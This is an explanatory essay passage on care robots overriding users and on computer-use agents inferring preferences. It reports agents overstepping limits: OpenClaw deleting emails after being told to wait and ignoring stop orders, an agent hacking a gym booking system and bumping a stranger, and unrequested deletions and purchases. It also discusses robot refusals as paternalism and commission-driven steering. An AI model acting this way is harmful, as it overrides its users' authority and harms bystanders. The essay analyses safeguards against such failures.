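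In one example, Mohammed has depression and breathing problems and lives in a care home that forbids smoking. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers him chewing gum, which is closer. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke, declines, and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues point out that the bag might have contained only his phone. They also admit that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the goal of staying healthy, leaves designers to decide when a robot should disobey, and gives no guidance for when users disagree. The smoking ban makes their case easier because the robot can appeal to a rule that applies to everyone, while in Mohammed's own home it could appeal only to his health.

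Other defenders say that whether a robot should refuse a request depends on its job. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) discusses an elderly person who asks for a fourth glass of wine. A robot responsible for that person's health should probably refuse, but in palliative care, where the aim is comfort, the harm to health would probably not matter. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that a robot may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term.

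Liedo disagrees, at least for older adults who are mentally competent. She argues that these robots should never independently override a user's decision, because such users are entitled to make bad choices about how much salt they eat, and relatives and doctors can still deal with the hard cases. She also draws on Ho's argument in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that some paternalistic acts are permissible for a human but not for a robot. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger probably may not. On this view, the right to interfere comes from a relationship that a robot, like the stranger, always lacks.

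A defender could reply that the robot may be acting for someone who does have that relationship, such as a daughter or a nurse. Liedo allows for this, and says people should then judge that person's decision by the usual ethical standards. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* would leave the choice to the older person when they and their carers have equally legitimate views of good care. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) says paternalism is unjustified when it overrides someone who is acting on well-informed, considered values. By that standard, the diabetic man who knows the risk and still wants his birthday cake should be allowed to have it.

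*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that asking a chosen group of experts or stakeholders which norms a company's robots should uphold is itself paternalistic, because that group is deciding what is good for everybody else. This is a fair warning about robots that refuse requests, but no manufacturer can avoid choosing norms completely, since a robot that always obeys also follows a norm that somebody picked.

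Many people think it matters who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll with 325 responses about two patients. One is Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. The other is a severely obese man who asks for junk food. In both cases, more than three quarters said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

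The drink does Emma the same harm whoever paid for the robot. If ownership decided the matter, a woman whose hospital had lent her a robot could not drink unless she could afford her own. Emma's disability matters more than who owns the robot, because a refusal takes away her only means of getting a drink, while a healthy man could walk to the fridge. The same dependence would give a robot great power over a patient if it refused all other tasks until she took her medicine. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* gives this as an example of paternalistic programming.

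### When may a robot report on someone?

A robot can also let a person do as they like but report it to somebody else. In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) asked 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK about this and similar conflicts. They held 21 focus groups, with separate groups for older people, for family and friends who cared for them, and for paid carers.

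In one scenario, Louis is 75, lives alone and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker sites where he loses money, but Louis doesn't want it to do either.

Participants generally put autonomy first, and they didn't think carers could interfere with how an older person chose to live just because it cost money. But the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall, even if Louis didn't want it to. Most favoured giving him time to get up first (one person suggested ten minutes), and they thought he could choose whom the robot called. Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring out such conflicts, and they didn't include homes where a robot serves several people.

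The groups disapproved much more of robots that tried to force people to change. In another scenario, Marie has leg ulcers and is supposed to walk more. Some participants worried that she might become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water so that she would have to get it herself.

Some participants assumed the older person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell recommend such an agreement, with a trial period and a say for the older person over who sees the robot's data. They also think a nurse shouldn't use the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth unless the patient consents.

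Agreement is weaker evidence of what someone wants if refusing would mean losing their home. One paid carer would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home without fall alerts. The person must also be able to understand what they are agreeing to. Liedo's argument covers only competent adults, and participants in the focus groups gave less weight to a person's choices as that person's mental abilities declined.

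Better engineering can sometimes reduce the conflict. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that monitors for falls in the bathroom. When an older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted to respect the request out of concern for dignity, while caregivers saw the observation as part of their duty. The researchers then designed software that analyses how the person's joints move without storing the camera footage. This prevents others from watching a recording, but the person may still feel watched.

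Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) stressed that responsibility for decisions affecting a patient's health should always rest with caregivers. That keeps the robot from making the decision, but it doesn't settle disagreements between patient and caregiver. For the grandfather who misses his tablets on card nights, the household could settle this in advance. He might agree that the robot will remind him once, tell no one about a single missed dose, and call a person he has named if he misses as many doses as his doctor considers dangerous. He should be able to change those terms later without asking whoever bought the robot.

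## How does the problem differ for an assistant on a computer?

A computer assistant tidying the grandfather's email could delete the message reminding him to renew his prescription, just as a household robot could put his pill box in a drawer. The assistant's instructions have the same gaps as the robot's. But it works much faster, and it can read years of a person's history before it starts.

### How a computer-use agent works

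Most computer-use agents work in a loop. A program sends a language model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as tapping a button or typing a name. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple and Ohio State University, tested agents that averaged 21 to 26 steps per task on a phone.

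An agent can also send commands directly to other software instead of using the screen. One command can search a mailbox, and another can trash everything the search found. Either way, the agent uses accounts the user has already logged in to, so anything it sends or buys is in her name.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to fit both the user's instructions and the record of earlier steps. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, makes room by replacing older parts of the conversation with a short summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on without it.

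| | Household robot | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of examples | About $60 for a usable hour of teleoperation | Little, because software can log or simulate clicks and keystrokes |
| Speed | Up to a few minutes to fold a towel | Hundreds of emails before the user can reach the machine |
| Undoing mistakes | Easy for a moved mug, impossible for a broken vase | Easy for an archived email, impossible for a message someone has read |
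| History it can read | What it has seen since it arrived | Years of messages, purchases and appointments |
| Other people affected | Mostly people in the home | Anyone the user deals with, and strangers who use the same services |

Researchers can reset a simulated phone in software, without putting physical objects back in place, so teaching an agent to operate an app takes little effort. This helps much less with teaching the agent what a person prefers, because a log of clicks, like a robot demonstration, doesn't show whether the person was happy with the result.

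A robot's slowness gives people some protection, because a resident who sees it carrying an old newspaper towards the recycling bin has time to call out. But the robot can't work out why she kept the paper. An assistant that reads her email might guess the reason from a message about her aunt's funeral, but to do so it also has to read what her relatives wrote to her in confidence.

### "Clear out my inbox"

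Suppose a woman with 4,000 messages in her inbox tells her assistant to clear it out. The assistant can look at everything she has done with email over the past ten years.

| What the agent has to decide | What her record shows | Does the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with shop newsletters | She has deleted 200 without opening one | Almost certainly |
| What to do with receipts | She moves them to a folder every January | Yes |
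| Whether an old email from her landlord matters | She read it once and left it there | No, because she may need it to get her deposit back or may have forgotten it |
| How far back to go | She has never done this before | No |
| Whether to archive messages or delete them | She has done both | No, because it depends on whether she has run out of storage or just dislikes the clutter |
| Whether to answer people she has neglected | She replies to her sister within a day and to a colleague hardly ever | No, and the colleague will notice |

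The record as a whole is also misleading, just as the mug was when it stayed on the desk because of the stairs. Her request shows that she didn't choose to keep many of those 4,000 messages, but not which ones.

Even an agent that sorted 99% of the messages correctly would mishandle 40 of them. A sensible agent would archive by default, ask how far back to go and whether she needs the space, and list the few messages it couldn't sort. Her answers might still depend on how it asked, since people often form such preferences only when asked.

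### Do agents know what to infer and what to ask?

Ning and colleagues built their benchmark around this difference between what an agent can look up and what only the user knows. They gave each agent a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some information the agent needs. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask about the time and the number of people. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

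A task counts as a success only if the agent carries out every required action and gets every personal detail right.

| Agent | Actions completed | Details right, if in the log | Details right, if only Jordan knows | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
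| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

The agents were much better at operating the phone than at doing what Jordan wanted, mainly because they rarely asked. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only Jordan knew, but even Opus 5, which asked the most, sent 0.35 messages per task. One agent that had to book a round trip didn't recognize that it needed to find out the dates, and accepted the ones the app had already filled in. In other cases, Qwen 3.8-27B considered asking in its written reasoning, but then settled on a guess.

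Telling an agent to ask questions helps it succeed more often, but it also sends the user more messages. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 to look for missing details and ask about them before starting, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. It also sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, or nearly eight extra messages for each extra success. More than half of the details it requested were ones it could have found in the log, didn't need or had already asked for.

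Giving an agent more history had mixed effects. Qwen 3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no log and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the task. The full log brought no more improvement. But as the model saw more of the log, it asked for fewer of the details that only Jordan could supply, down from 33.6% to 21.2%. So an assistant may not need ten years of email in its context to learn someone's habits, and having more to read may make it guess when it should ask.

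These figures come from one invented user, whose habits were unusually clear because the researchers edited the log wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Preferences would be harder to infer from a real inbox. The researchers also tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' defaults, so guessing failed more often than it might in ordinary life.

Other benchmarks score unstated preferences in different ways. *PersonalAlign* (2026) removes from each instruction only those preferences that can be found in long-term phone records, so an agent can do well without ever asking. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) has 86 personalised tasks on a simulated Android phone, 42 general tasks, and 64 in which the agent has to decide whether to act without being asked. A program checks the results. FingerTip 20K, a 2025 dataset, also covers unprompted help, using long-term logs of phone use.

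### Learning when to speak up

An assistant that offers help unprompted has to judge whether the offer is welcome. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to teach this judgement without collecting anyone's private data. They took 1,000 invented adults from a collection based on US census statistics and had the language model GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At suitable moments, a simulated assistant offered help, and the simulated person said whether the offer was welcome and how they would have liked it. This produced about 100,000 training examples, which the researchers labelled with five kinds of preference, such as timing, tone and how much the assistant may do without asking.

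They used the examples to train a model small enough for a phone. The phone then adapts it to its owner without retraining. Suppose she rejects an interruption and writes that she wants fewer of them while she works. The phone runs both the rejected message and her comment through the model and records the numbers inside the network. For each kind of preference *k*, it keeps the average difference between what she wanted and what she rejected, *v*ₖ, and adds it to the network's internal state *h* whenever the assistant responds:

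*h*′ = *h* + Σ αₖ*v*ₖ

The strength αₖ grows when she complains again and fades when she stops, so an old complaint doesn't silence the assistant forever.

In simulation, the untrained model chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 14% of the time, and the model trained on the personas did so 82% of the time. But the same language model had written the personas' reactions and then judged the assistant. With individual adaptation switched on, the assistant scored 88% when GPT-4.1 simulated the users, 55% when Claude Sonnet 4 did and 40% when Llama 3.1 did. Much of what the assistant learned may have been specific to how GPT-4.1 simulates people's reactions. Increasing the number of personas from 100 to 1,000 did not improve results overall, perhaps because the extra ones repeated the same preferences.

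The researchers then asked 34 people to read ten short illustrated scenes each and choose between a personalised reply and a standard one. Participants preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, but those replies were tailored to invented personas whose preferences the participants had never seen. The result suggests that the trained assistant has better manners in general, which is useful, but it is little evidence that the assistant can adapt to a particular person.

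A second test with the same people came closer to that question, though nobody in the study had a real meeting interrupted. They rated the assistant over ten more scenes. Depending on the group, it adapted to their feedback every time, every other time or never. People whose assistant always adapted gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than people whose assistant never did. Xuan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people.

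### When agents delete, book or buy the wrong thing

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began trashing messages anyway. She asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times from her phone to stop. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She had to run to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

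Yue thinks the agent lost the instruction when the size of her inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out the rule about waiting. The Daily Star reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is poor evidence that the agent still had the rule while it was deleting, because her question had just repeated it.

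Compaction doesn't explain why three new orders to stop had no effect. Perhaps the agent ignored them, or perhaps the program didn't pass them on until it had finished its current job. Yue also told an X user that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed something.

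A man in Australia asked his OpenClaw agent to get him into a full gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw and booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it moved him up by removing a stranger. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether he was supposed to tell it to book a class without hacking anything. He had left out an instruction that no reasonable person would think to give, just as a diner wouldn't think to forbid a robot waiter to knock over the wine cabinet.

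Some failures happen even when the assistant understands what the user wants. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes a complaint by the investor Nick Davidov that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files, deleted about 15 years of family photos. He had asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be empty. If that is right, the agent understood the request but carried it out incorrectly, and a clearer instruction would not have saved the photos.

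### Approval prompts

Yue did require approval, but her rule was a sentence in a conversation, which compaction could remove. If the email software had required her to click a button before it trashed anything, the agent could have lost the rule without doing any damage. An approval rule is much safer in the software that carries out the action than in the model that requests it.

A button protects her only if she reads it. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. People may take more care over their own email than over an app's technical permissions, but an agent can also ask far more often. One that cleared 4,000 messages in batches of 20 would need 200 approvals, which would take about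 17 minutes at five seconds each. She would probably stop reading long before the end. A single prompt for the whole job would be quicker, but it would hide the landlord's email among thousands of newsletters.

People also become less careful when an assistant succeeds. Yue said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Prompts are therefore best kept for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as permanent deletion, payments and messages to people the user has never written to.

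The wording of a request for approval matters too. The man at the gym would have approved "Move you up the waiting list" but might have refused "Cancel another customer's place". An agent that writes its own requests will tend to describe the goal, so the booking system should describe the action instead.

Approvals also help in later disputes about who was responsible. Fortune (2026) points out that a shop may recognise the company behind an agent but not the particular agent. Investigators who trace a purchase still need evidence that the user authorised it. At a conference in March, the researcher Kate Crawford called for an audit trail covering the whole process. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports her complaint that companies too often blame the algorithm.

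### Spending limits and undo

A spending limit caps the size of a loss but doesn't prevent unwanted purchases below the limit. In 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen and had them delivered (*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*, 2025). The agent had been asked to compare prices, so the purchase went beyond its instructions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the bill at $31.43 and notes that the purchase went through despite a safety protocol. One of Xuan and colleagues' example preferences is to ask before any purchase over $50, which would not have stopped this one.

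Limits on the number of actions may help more. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how an engineer, Chris Boyd, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. A cap of 20 messages an hour would have stopped it early, whatever the cause. A similar cap on deletions would have given Yue time to reach her computer.

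Undo works well when the software keeps a copy and the agent can't bypass that safeguard. Davidov's agent deleted the photos with a command that skipped the Trash folder, and NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped him restore them through an iCloud feature. A safer design would permit the agent to move files to the trash, but not to empty the trash or delete files directly.

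Undoing a change doesn't help if it has affected somebody else. Boyd's contacts had already received the messages, and the Australian government's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), notes that the gym agent couldn't reverse the stranger's removal from the waiting list. The user also has to notice the mistake in time. The woman with 4,000 messages may not look for her landlord's email until she moves out, and if the agent moved it to the trash a year earlier, it will probably be gone.

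### Who else is paying the assistant's maker?

These remedies assume that the agent is trying to serve its user. Its maker may also earn money from advertisers or take a commission on what the agent buys. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller almost equally well, one worth 10 to her and the other 9.8, and only the second pays the maker $10 per booking. If the agent ranks options by

*U* + κ*C*

where *U* is the value to her, *C* is the commission in dollars and κ is the weight on commission, then a κ of only 0.05 raises the second hotel's score to 10.3. She loses 0.2, which she will probably never notice. Over a million such bookings, the maker gains $10 million.

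If a company tests several versions of its assistant and keeps whichever earns the most, it may end up with one that behaves as if κ were in the program, even if nobody wrote it there. That version might also ask fewer questions, because a traveller asked to choose between the two hotels may pick the one that pays the company nothing.

The inbox raises a similar conflict. Shop newsletters are among the easiest messages to delete, but if the assistant's maker sells advertising, it has a reason to decide that the user would like to keep some of them. The history an assistant uses to choose what to delete is also valuable to advertisers. For example, a message about an aunt's funeral could help the assistant recognize that an old newspaper is worth keeping, but it could also help an advertiser sell flowers.

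Commissions can help the user by paying for a service she couldn't otherwise afford. A company that steered people towards bad hotels would also lose customers, but not if the difference was too small for them to notice. Charging a subscription instead doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because the company may still prefer to send her to its own shop.

Showing the commission in the approval prompt would help users who read the prompt. A consumer group or regulator could also test for steering by giving an agent the same request many times on a simulated phone and switching which hotel pays the commission. If the agent picks a hotel more often when that hotel pays, the commission is influencing its choice. An ordinary benchmark score might not reveal this, because either hotel could satisfy every preference on the list.
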